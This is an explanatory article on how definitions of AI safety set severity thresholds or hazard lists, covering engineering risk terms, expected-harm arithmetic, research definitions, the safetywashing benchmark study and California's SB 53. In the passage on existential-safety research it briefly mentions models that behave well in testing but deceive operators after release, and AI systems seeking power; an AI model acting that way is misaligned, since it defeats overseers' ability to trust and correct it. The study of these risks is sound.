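# Definitions of AI safety that leave out lesser harms

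## What AI safety, harm and risk mean

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm. It covers problems ranging from driverless cars that misread road signs to future systems that might escape human control. People disagree about which harms count. Under a broad definition, any harm from developing or using AI does, including a biased hiring tool as well as an engineered pandemic. Narrow definitions exclude some harms by design and leave them to other fields and laws. They may set a minimum size of harm (a severity threshold) or include only a short list of dangers (a hazard list).

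Lesser harms are those below the limit set by the definition in use, so if a definition starts at a thousand deaths, one death is a lesser harm. Lesser harms can still be important, and many happen every day. Most of the terms needed to work out what a narrow definition leaves out come from the engineers who make machinery, aircraft and chemical plants safe.

### Harm, hazard, risk and severity

Harm is damage to someone's or something's interests. Engineers usually consider only a few of these interests. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for writers of product standards, limits harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment.

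A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a paper about robots that take instructions from a language model, lists a hot surface, a sharp edge and a heavy load as examples. It follows a machinery standard in distinguishing a hazard from a hazardous situation, which begins when a person comes within reach of the hazard. A hot stove in a locked, empty kitchen is a hazard, but it hurts nobody. If a child comes within reach of the stove, that is a hazardous situation, and the burn that may follow is the harm.

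Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In the ISO/IEC scheme, likelihood depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. A designer can therefore reduce risk in several ways. For example, a lock on the kitchen door lowers the risk from the stove by keeping people away from it, even though the stove stays just as hot.

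Severity is how bad the harm is, and it needs a unit. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter from a safety-engineering book, suggests counting deaths and injuries, the replacement cost of property and the expected cost of cleaning up pollution. The British product-safety office, OPSS, describes a scale with four categories that depend partly on whether the victim can recover. The lowest category covers effects that first aid can treat, and the highest includes death. For AI, *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines severity more broadly, as the magnitude of any negative impact on a person, group, organisation, society or the environment. Anyone setting a severity threshold has to choose the unit first, because a limit in dollars and a limit in deaths cover different events.

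François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, observe that writers on AI often blur these terms, and argue that the distinctions matter once people ask who intended a harm and who is responsible for it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, illustrates how the terms relate with an example from language models. The hazard is that a model produces text whose bias harms or benefits some groups disproportionately. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical", since incitement or discrimination may injure several people physically or mentally. She rates the likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. The risk is the combination of these two ratings, whereas the biased text itself is a hazard, even if the model produces it daily.

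### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

The classic engineering definition of safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". ISO/IEC (1990) used those words in an early edition of the same guide and credited them to a 1986 document. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety in almost the same way, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm "caused by the use of AI".

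The word "unacceptable" matters because nearly every useful product has some hazard in it. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from all hazards. A product is safe when society, with its current values, tolerates the remaining risk in that setting. No calculation can determine how much risk is tolerable. Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, treats this as a social question, asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, and wants the people affected, or regulators on their behalf, to help decide.

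The engineering definition also has a limit, but where a severity threshold excludes minor injuries however often they happen, an engineer considers likelihood and severity together to decide whether a risk is tolerable. Frequent minor injuries can therefore be an intolerable risk, and a terrible accident can be a tolerable one if it is improbable enough.

The engineering tradition does leave out whole kinds of harm. According to Habli, system safety has mainly dealt with damage to physical health and then to property, and has more recently added psychological well-being and the environment. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, similarly defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The framework lists privacy and fairness as separate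 characteristics of trustworthy AI, so a credit model that discriminates against women would fail on fairness but could still count as safe. NIST still asks organisations to manage such discrimination as a fairness problem.

The traditional list of harms is a convention, and not everyone who accepts the engineering method keeps to it. In Khlaaf's example of a biased language model, discrimination can go into an ordinary hazard table once an assessor traces it to an injury or a serious error about someone. Habli would include bias, misinformation and loss of privacy directly, provided the wider field keeps the specialist methods that engineers have built for physical and psychological harm.

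### Four ways to narrow a definition

An author can narrow a definition of AI safety by the size of the harm, the kind of harm, the hazard, or the type of AI system.

The simplest of these limits is on the size of the harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It cites a framework by Clymer and colleagues that deals with catastrophe, meaning "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". A size limit doesn't have to include a number. In a passage that appears in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers leave the exact threshold for "severe harm" open and add that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". Taken literally, this is an odd rule, because it excludes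 harms for being frequent, whereas frequency raises the risk in the engineering definition.

The standards bodies narrow their definitions by kind of harm, including only harm to health, property and the environment. They leave out other kinds of harm regardless of size. Discrimination against ten million people, for example, falls outside these definitions unless it also damages their health or property.

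A definition can narrow AI safety by hazard, covering only certain sources of harm, such as help with biological weapons. It can also divide harms by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) confines safety to unintended harm and assigns deliberate attacks to security, on the grounds that the two call for different tools. A checksum, for example, catches accidental errors in a message, but an adversary who alters the message can recompute it. Under this definition, when a hacked car crashes, a security breach has led to a safety failure. By contrast, the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes malicious misuse, defining a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction.

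The same report also limits the type of system it considers. It covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks, so a program built solely to score loan applications is outside its scope. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what these systems can do. They say this makes the report narrower than the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The report still covers scams, fake intimate images and effects on jobs, which shows that a definition can be narrow in the systems it covers without being limited to catastrophes.

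Three invented cases show how much the definitions differ: a robot breaks one worker's arm, a lender's model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, and an AI failure kills 5,000 people. The table compares the engineering definition and the catastrophe-only definition with a broader scheme from the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which counts injury to a single person and violations of human rights as "AI incidents".

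| Definition | One broken arm | Ethnic discrimination in lending | 5,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| ISO/IEC, harm | Counts | Does not count by itself | Counts |
| Clymer and colleagues, catastrophe | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

Engineering safety and catastrophe-only safety both leave out the discrimination, but only engineering safety covers the broken arm. Factory inspectors and machine designers have spent much of their effort on injuries of that severity.

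A size threshold for harm is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a hazard, because one hazard can lead to harms of many sizes. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a developer who has specified a system's goal wrongly, which safety researchers already recognise as a hazard. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars of damage, or only when a certain number of deaths is foreseeable, and who decides. Under the engineering definition, the faulty goal is a hazard from the start because it is a potential source of harm. A threshold applies to outcomes, which nobody knows yet when the fault is easiest to fix.

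### What a severity threshold does to expected harm

A little arithmetic makes the effect of a threshold exact. Give each possible outcome *i* a probability pᵢ of happening in a given year and a severity sᵢ. The total expected harm H is the sum of probability times severity over all outcomes:

H = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

This is the "expected value" of probability theory, the average yearly harm over a very long run of years. The practice of measuring risk this way is old; *Definitions and Terminology* traces it to a paper that the mathematician Abraham de Moivre published in 1711. A severity threshold T keeps only some of the terms:

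H(T) = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ, counting only outcomes with sᵢ ≥ T

Suppose criminals use AI to commit one million frauds a year, each costing the victim $2,000. These frauds are practically certain, so their expected cost is 1,000,000 × $2,000, or $2 billion a year. Suppose AI also creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $50 billion. The disaster's expected cost is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. The total expected cost is $2.5 billion a year.

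A definition with a threshold of $1 billion per event would exclude all one million frauds, since each costs far less than that, but include the disaster. It would leave out $2 billion of expected loss, four fifths of the total, and keep $0.5 billion. The disaster would need a yearly probability of 4%, or a cost of $200 billion, to match the frauds' expected loss.

The result depends heavily on the words "per event". If the rule added up losses over a year, the frauds would total $2 billion and easily exceed the threshold. They would also exceed it if the rule treated all frauds committed with one AI model as one event. A threshold is therefore incomplete without a rule for grouping harms.

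Adding up harms in dollars also assumes that every harm can go on the same scale, and *Definitions and Terminology* cautions against that assumption. An analyst may prefer to keep separate totals for deaths, disabilities, property and damaged ecosystems, without converting one into another. Each total would then need its own threshold.

### Why someone might still choose the threshold

Sensible people care about more than expected cost, so someone who has followed the arithmetic might still pick the $1 billion threshold.

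One reason to define AI safety around only the largest harms is that some of them are irreversible. A person who loses $2,000 can usually recover, and a bank can sometimes refund the money. Human extinction leaves nobody to recover, and an average over many years means little if extinction could cut those years short. This argument is strong for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It is much weaker for a $50 billion loss, which a large economy can recover from in time. A harm also doesn't have to reach a particular size to be irreversible, since a single death is. Someone who cares mainly about permanence would do better to include it in the definition than to use a dollar figure as a proxy.

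A second reason, which applies more directly to the invented disaster, is that it is harder to insure against than fraud. If the frauds are largely independent of one another, their total changes little from year to year, and an insurer can spread the cost over millions of customers for a modest premium. The disaster would cause a $50 billion loss all at once. An insurer would have to hold enormous reserves against an event that may not happen for a century, and spreading the cost among customers would help little if the disaster struck most of them together. The victims or the state would bear the uninsured losses, so a dollar of expected loss from the disaster can do more damage than a dollar of expected loss from fraud.

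Frequent harms are also easier to reduce by trial and error. With a million frauds a year, banks and police have plenty of cases to study, and they can try a new check in one region and see within months whether losses fall. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, so a decade without a disaster is little evidence about whether the safeguards work. For the worst risks, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that learning from failure is impossible by definition, so prevention has to come first. People could still learn from a $50 billion disaster, because there would be survivors, but such lessons would be rare and very expensive.

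The same scarcity of cases also makes the 1% estimate doubtful. Nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented event from a record of past ones, and averages mislead where extreme events are more common than a bell curve implies. *Definitions and Terminology* connects this worry with Nassim Taleb's writing on "black swans". If the true chance were 5%, the disaster's expected cost would be $2.5 billion a year, more than that of the frauds. The fraud figure could hardly be wrong by a factor of five without somebody noticing.

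All of this supports giving a large harm extra weight, but it does less to justify giving small harms no weight, as a threshold does. A threshold of $1 billion excludes a loss of $999 million entirely. An analyst could instead multiply severe losses by some factor before adding up all the losses. In the example, any factor above four would rank the disaster above the frauds and still include the frauds in the total. But someone would have to find and count the frauds and defend the choice of factor. A threshold avoids that work, which may be a large part of its appeal to a small research team or a new regulator.

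## Research definitions limited to severe harm, and the reasons for them

Researchers who exclude lesser harms from AI safety disagree about how bad a harm must be to count. One definition excludes only trivial faults, such as a blurry film, while another includes only harms about as bad as human extinction.

### From harmful predictions to rare disasters

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), the IBM researcher Varshney set the limit near the bottom of that range. Machine learning means training a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. Varshney knew of no earlier work that had analysed it with a precise definition of safety. He counted an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeded some threshold. He defined safety as reducing both the expected cost of harms and the possibility of harms that nobody could predict because the training data did not cover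 them.

His examples show roughly where the threshold lies, though he gives no figure for it. Medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing are above it, because a wrong prediction can change someone's life. Choosing how much to compress a video stream, or which news story to put at the top of a web page, is below it.

The threshold helps an engineer choose methods. Standard machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on its training examples:

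average error = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here m is the number of examples, h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and L measures the gap between them. A low average error is good enough for a news site that learns from billions of clicks. A hospital that uses a model on a handful of patients has more reason to worry about the worst error, and its patients may differ from the people in the training data. For consequential uses like this, Varshney recommends extra protection, such as models that people can interpret, or programs that decline to answer hard cases and pass them to a person.

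Varshney also counts fairness as part of safety. He compares a limit on how much worse a protected group may fare to the extra strength that engineers build into a structure. A lender whose model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity would therefore have a safety problem, although the ISO/IEC definition of harm excludes such discrimination. A severity threshold can be low enough to include many harms to individuals.

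*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail events are unusual cases that a system has rarely or never encountered in training. For example, a stop sign can be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, and a car that misreads it may kill someone. A larger example in the paper is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and shares lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

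Emphasizing large harms does not exclude smaller ones, so a single fatal crash at an unusual stop sign still belongs to this field. Hendrycks and colleagues narrow the field by subject instead. They "strongly support" research on privacy, fairness and ethics, but leave it out "for purposes of scope". They give more weight to the size of harms when they rank problems by importance. The lowest grade goes to work that reduces the risk of catastrophes and the higher grades to work that directly reduces the risk of permanent ones, so a problem that caused a million small harms but no catastrophe would get no grade.

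Hendrycks and a co-author later explained in a post that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The phrase "long-tail risks" may therefore understate how much the most extreme outcomes guided the choice of problems.

### A separate name for existential safety

"AI safety" came to mean different things to different people. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay on the field's vocabulary, quotes a 2021 doctoral thesis as saying that the term had until recently been the most common name for technical work on existential risk from AI. Other people used it for the safety of self-driving cars. A student could join an AI safety project expecting to work on preventing collisions and find that everyone else was worried about human extinction. Some researchers switched to "alignment", which usually means getting an AI system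 to do what a person or institution wants, while others wanted a phrase that named the danger itself.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) used the term "existential safety" and assessed 29 research directions by how each might help prevent human extinction. They chose extinction over the wider class of global catastrophes for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability", meaning that it is fairly clear what extinction would be and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. They added that leaving out other social issues was not a judgement of those issues' importance.

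They also expected some of the omitted problems to matter later. An unfair lending model does not threaten humanity, but if AI systems gained much more influence over the world, unjust control of them could threaten human survival, much as a badly run government can endanger the public.

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, then widened the test to include risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". A permanent worldwide dictatorship might qualify. The wider test loses some of the concreteness that had made extinction an attractive criterion, because two people could agree on everything such a dictatorship would do and still disagree about whether it was as bad as extinction.

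Critch did not want "AI safety" to take on the narrow meaning. He uses the term to cover self-driving cars as well as superintelligence, with existential safety as an extreme special case. Giving the narrow meaning its own name is considerate to people who work on lesser harms, because redefining "AI safety" itself may leave their work outside what they thought was their field.

Some researchers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default would rather drop the word "safety". To them it suggests never taking a risk, and a machine can be perfectly safe while doing nothing useful. They want to weigh safety against benefits, as ordinary engineers do. Their goal is for AI to bring about an excellent long-term future without killing everyone along the way, which is very different from preventing every harm.

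Some research definitions of safety set a very low bar. Under one, a highly capable AI is safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Taken literally, this would include a system certain to kill 900 million. The reasoning is that current methods are almost certain to end in disaster, so anyone who could get the chance below 50% with a useful system would have done most of the work and could easily reduce it much further.

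They use the analogy of a randomised calculation that is right 51% of the time. Programmers can make it reliable by repeating it, since the majority answer from about 13,500 independent runs is right about 99% of the time. But nobody can deploy a possibly lethal AI 13,500 times and go with the majority. Improving the design might still become easier after a first success, but the analogy is weak evidence that it would.

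### Three projects under one test

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* gives the most detailed test of which research qualifies. The non-profit has long focused on existential risks, which it defines in the usual way to include more than extinction. Its definition covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research could make one less likely. It also covers technical research that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to "extremely low levels".

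The institute counts work on lesser harms only if it is part of a "coherent plan" for generalising the work and applying it to existential risk. Its examples of such harms are collisions between autonomous vehicles and racial discrimination in predictions of who will reoffend. The institute applies the same condition to research that simply makes AI more competent.

The institute accepts interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, "to the extent that" it helps people analyse whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe in circumstances unlike those it has encountered before. A method for finding out whether a model that behaves well in testing would deceive its operators after release easily qualifies, but a tool that shows a bank why its model rejected an applicant does not qualify by itself. Both could use the same technique, though,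 and the phrase "to the extent that" sets no minimum for how much the research must help.

Another team builds a filter to stop a chatbot from producing hate speech. The institute does not mention hate speech, but the filter closely resembles its examples of lesser harms, so by default it would not count as existential safety research. It could count if the team planned to develop a filter that holds up against determined users, test it on hate speech, and then apply the method to requests for help with engineered viruses. Two teams could therefore write identical software, and only the one with this plan would qualify. It is unclear who decides whether a plan is coherent, or whether the work still counts if the team never moves beyond hate speech.

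A theorist who wants to prove when an AI system would seek power qualifies more easily. The institute lists research on objectives that do not encourage a system to amass resources, and on formal theories that help predict existential catastrophes. It also accepts arguments that existing research agendas are "misguided", so the theorist might qualify by making one. It is unclear how closely the mathematics must match real machines. It may take years to learn whether a theorem about an idealised agent with unlimited computing power is relevant.

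The test also depends on forecasts of what research will lead to, and well-informed people disagree about these. Critch scored several research areas out of ten for their helpfulness to existential safety, and called the scores "entirely subjective". He gave a 1 to work on keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions, because he thought it would mostly lead companies to release AI sooner. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in reply that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case better methods would also make the released systems more reliable. Critch answered that reliability dominates the decision. Whether this research counts as existential safety therefore depends partly on how companies decide when to release AI.

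In the same set of scores, Critch gave fairness research 6 and interpretability 8, but gave only 1 to preference learning, which tries to teach AI systems what people want. His reason was that governments can more easily insist on something the public demands, such as fair treatment, once researchers show that companies can provide it, and he thought the world would need that kind of control over AI to avoid extinction. By this reasoning, even the hate-speech filter might help somewhat to prevent extinction.

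### What researchers hope to gain

With a narrow scope, people can agree on what they are trying to prevent. Critch and Krueger chose extinction for this reason, and a goal like "making AI good for society" would not produce the same agreement. But as the three projects show, agreeing on the outcome to avoid does not make it clear which work helps to avoid it. Work on lesser harms is also often easier to test. A team that works on chatbot fraud can count the victims before and after, whereas nobody can observe an extinction that a project prevented.

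A narrow scope may also let people work on problems that fit their expertise. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) asked readers to imagine that OSHA, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent workplace discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, make sure that every product is safe and reduce carbon emissions. He argued that no agency or profession could handle every possible effect of AI. He thought the people who guard against nuclear disaster and bioweapons probably should not also be making sure that image generators reflect ethnic diversity.

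This is a good argument against giving one body too much to do, but a poor one for a severity threshold. OSHA's remit is limited by the kind of harm, not its severity, and includes one worker's fall from a ladder. OSHA can leave discrimination, product safety and pollution to other US agencies. An AI safety body modelled on OSHA would deal with small injuries as well as large ones, and would need other bodies to deal with other kinds of harm.

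Severe and lesser harms do not always require different expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues put a misread stop sign and a trillion-dollar market crash under the same research problem, and the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to studying large and small harms separately.

Another reason is the worry that a name covering every problem will no longer direct attention to any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks use AI to make fair loans need different names. He thinks it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also guessed that some AI bias researchers were deliberately broadening the vocabulary to end work on preventing extinction, but he offered no evidence in the article.

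Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, made the milder suggestion that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes" rather than "safety". That would prevent much of the confusion without giving any one group exclusive use of the word "safety".

People who complain that the term has been diluted assume that the narrow meaning came first. Albergotti says it did, and that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" belonged to a small group concerned with catastrophe. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it. Varshney's 2016 paper, which discusses loans and prison sentences, gives Nelson some support. It shows that the broad definition was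 already in use by 2016, though not which definition was more common.

The last reason for a narrow definition is the hope of keeping AI safety out of partisan politics. In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House on AI discussed what the term should include. One attendee worried that grouping content moderation with bioweapons would make "AI safety" a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* suggests that early work on racial and gender bias did make the field easier to attack, and that the attacks led to some rebranding as "AI security". The essay expresses uncertainty about how well the attacks otherwise succeeded.

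Yet many lesser harms are not especially partisan. Nelson said that addressing young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers all had some support from both parties. If the aim is to avoid partisan disputes, it would be more direct to leave out the disputed topics than the lesser harms.

### Two complaints about Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, is a common example of a definition of safety that became too broad. John Tasioulas, the director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, wrote in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that the declaration stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN's development goals.

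Tasioulas objected at least as much to the narrow definition as to the broad one, although out of context his remark sounds like a plea for a narrower definition. He went on to hope that the breadth was an admission that the "existential risk" framing had been "unduly restrictive if not also deeply misleading".

He also wondered whether the organisers had simply wanted a politically neutral idea to unite different factions. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* similarly describes the talk of safety as "a politically neutral banner" for industry, government and civil society. The fear in Semafor is the opposite, that a broad meaning starts political fights. Both could be right at different times, because a vague word helps people to sign a declaration but they can still disagree later over how to spend a budget.

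In the same University of Oxford collection, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. He thought this ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. Tasioulas was describing the text of the declaration, whereas Mittelstadt was criticizing the summit's focus on frontier AI. Governments can endorse a wide range of values in writing and still spend most of their time on a few hazards.

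### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give a more systematic account of how the meaning has grown. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts of harm tend to expand over time, downward to include milder cases and outward to include new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. Downward creep added single and unintended acts, and outward creep added bullying among adults at work and abuse online.

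To measure creep, they start from the engineering definition of safety, which traditionally covers health, property and the environment. They chose it because many writers see AI safety as a branch or descendant of safety engineering, industrial standards already use the definition, and engineers broadly agree on what it means. This baseline also includes trauma and other severe psychological injury, and engineers study mental strain that leads to accidents, as when crowded cockpit displays overload a pilot.

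The expansion to less severe harms is mainly about mental health. Researchers now discuss anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots as safety problems, and some have proposed tests of a model's effect on its users' wellbeing. The same concern extends to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Varshney counted ranking news stories among the harmless uses, which seems reasonable for one headline but less so for years of personalised feeds. Fearnley and Habli think concern for vulnerable people drives much of this change, because a conversation that hardly affects most users may be dangerous for someone who is already ill.

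Broader definitions make two large additions. One is systemic injustice, such as discrimination in hiring or damage to democratic institutions. The UK's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government for an "expansive" definition. The other is existential risk.

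Existential risk is therefore also a recent addition to the meaning of safety. Anyone who wants to exclude bias because it stretches the traditional meaning has the same reason to exclude risks to humanity's long-term future.

Treating extinction as a familiar kind of harm does not justify a catastrophe-only definition, which would still exclude the burns, broken bones and single deaths that engineers have always worked to prevent. A defender of such a definition could argue, with some justification, that extinction is hardly a new kind of harm, since engineers have always counted deaths and a machine that killed everyone would plainly have failed the engineering definition. Fearnley and Habli call existential risk new partly because it also covers the loss of human autonomy and of humanity's capacity to create value, and partly because it is so speculative.

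The choice of baseline affects the result. If Fearnley and Habli had started from the small group that Albergotti describes, they would have treated existential risk as the original meaning and bias as the addition. Their paper establishes through examples that people now use "safety" in all these ways, but it does not count how often writers use each meaning.

They attribute much of the expansion to the technology. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules in one setting, so engineers could list the ways they might fail. AI systems hold conversations, adapt to individuals and reach millions of people, and they can cause harms that a boiler or a signalling system could not.

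Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the broader meaning. First, it makes risk management more complete, because people who examine many kinds of harm together are more likely to notice how they interact. Second, most safety cases have dealt with physical harm, but once "safe" can mean several things, developers have to say which harms they considered, how they reduced them, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This is plausible, although a developer could also exploit the vagueness by choosing the meaning its product satisfies.

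The first drawback is conflict within the field. Fearnley and Habli quote Tasioulas and Albergotti as sources for the worry that including injustice will overload AI safety and make the concept too vague to use. The quotation from Tasioulas stops just before he attacks the existential-risk framing, so he supports this worry less than he appears to.

Including existential risk has caused its own backlash. Some researchers on safe AI do not want to be associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. This backlash also weakens the case that a narrow definition avoids factional disputes. Another drawback is that if nobody knows whether unfairness is a matter for safety, ethics or governance, it is harder to say who should fix it and how.

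Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether expanding the meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the word "operationally meaningless", but that clinging to the traditional definition could miss serious harms from advanced AI. They advise people to state which definition they are using, which is reasonable because the history of a word cannot settle what it should cover.

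### Safetywashing

Fearnley and Habli also warn that a loose definition allows "safetywashing", or presenting an improvement in a model's general abilities as an improvement in its safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) present data on this practice and propose defining AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". This definition also leaves things out, but not on the basis of how large a harm is.

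To find out what is separable, Ren and colleagues compared 27 base models, which have had only their initial training, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. They began with 12 tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns so that each had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the combination of tests along which the models differed most. Each model's position along it is its capability score:

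capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

PC₁ is the list of weights that the technique gives to the 12 tests. The weighted sum of a model's test scores captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, to measure how closely each safety benchmark followed the capability score. At 100%, models rank in the same order on safety as on capability, and at −100% the order is reversed. They called correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives some of the results for chat models, with each benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

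| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little stereotyping | 28.5% |
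| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fall back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety, when the model had only become more capable.

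These results do not support leaving out lesser harms. All three bias tests in the table have low correlations with capability, so research that improves scores on them qualifies under the proposed definition. QuALITY and GPQA have much higher correlations, although researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Much of the interest in that problem comes from fear of superhuman AI, so a definition limited to catastrophic harm would have included these two benchmarks and excluded the bias tests.

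The reverse pattern does not hold consistently either. The biosecurity test concerns a catastrophic hazard and clearly measures something other than general ability, since more capable models do worse on it. Two other bias benchmarks, Winogender and the unambiguous questions in BBQ, have correlations with general ability above 75%. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure each benchmark's correlation, because intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks are separable from it.

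They also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too. The figures can change as models improve. Some older tests of resistance to misleading text may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 their scores mostly tracked it. The models in the study are much weaker than today's, so its exact percentages may be out of date.

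A high correlation suggests that better models will score better, and Ren and colleagues reasonably advise safety researchers to look for problems that will not improve in this way. But the correlation does not show that a harm is unimportant, or even that it is shrinking. Benchmarks measure how a model behaves, and the amount of harm also depends on how many people use the model. If a new model gives dangerous medical advice half as often as the old one and ten times as many people ask for it, five times as many people will receive it.

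## Casualty and damage thresholds in law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses "catastrophic risk" from frontier models. It reserves that term for harms above a set number of casualties or a set dollar amount of damage.

SB 53 mostly requires documentation. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. The law's definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which dangers the largest AI companies must assess and report.

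### The definition, clause by clause

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the enacted text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law sets several conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the act defines neither word. In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and a risk is material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The foreseeability requirement excludes completely unexpected harms, which Varshney's definition of safety explicitly includes. The wording also doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. A one-in-ten chance of a massacre is surely material and a one-in-a-trillion chance surely isn't, but a company that estimates the chance at one in ten thousand has to decide for itself whether the risk is material.

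The risk must come from a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A model trained with fewer operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk under the act, whatever its capabilities. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may also become dangerous and might need another law. The act's whistleblower rules are slightly wider and cover any general-purpose model from a frontier developer.

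The developer's work with the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be the main cause. If a terrorist releases a nerve agent made with instructions from the model, the model's contribution can still count, even though the terrorist is more to blame.

To meet the act's threshold, the possible harm must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Fifty-one serious injuries would be enough, even with no deaths. The act doesn't define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether lasting psychological trauma would count. The two limits are separate, so an event with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither.

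Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count toward the total. The losses in the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, would be excluded.

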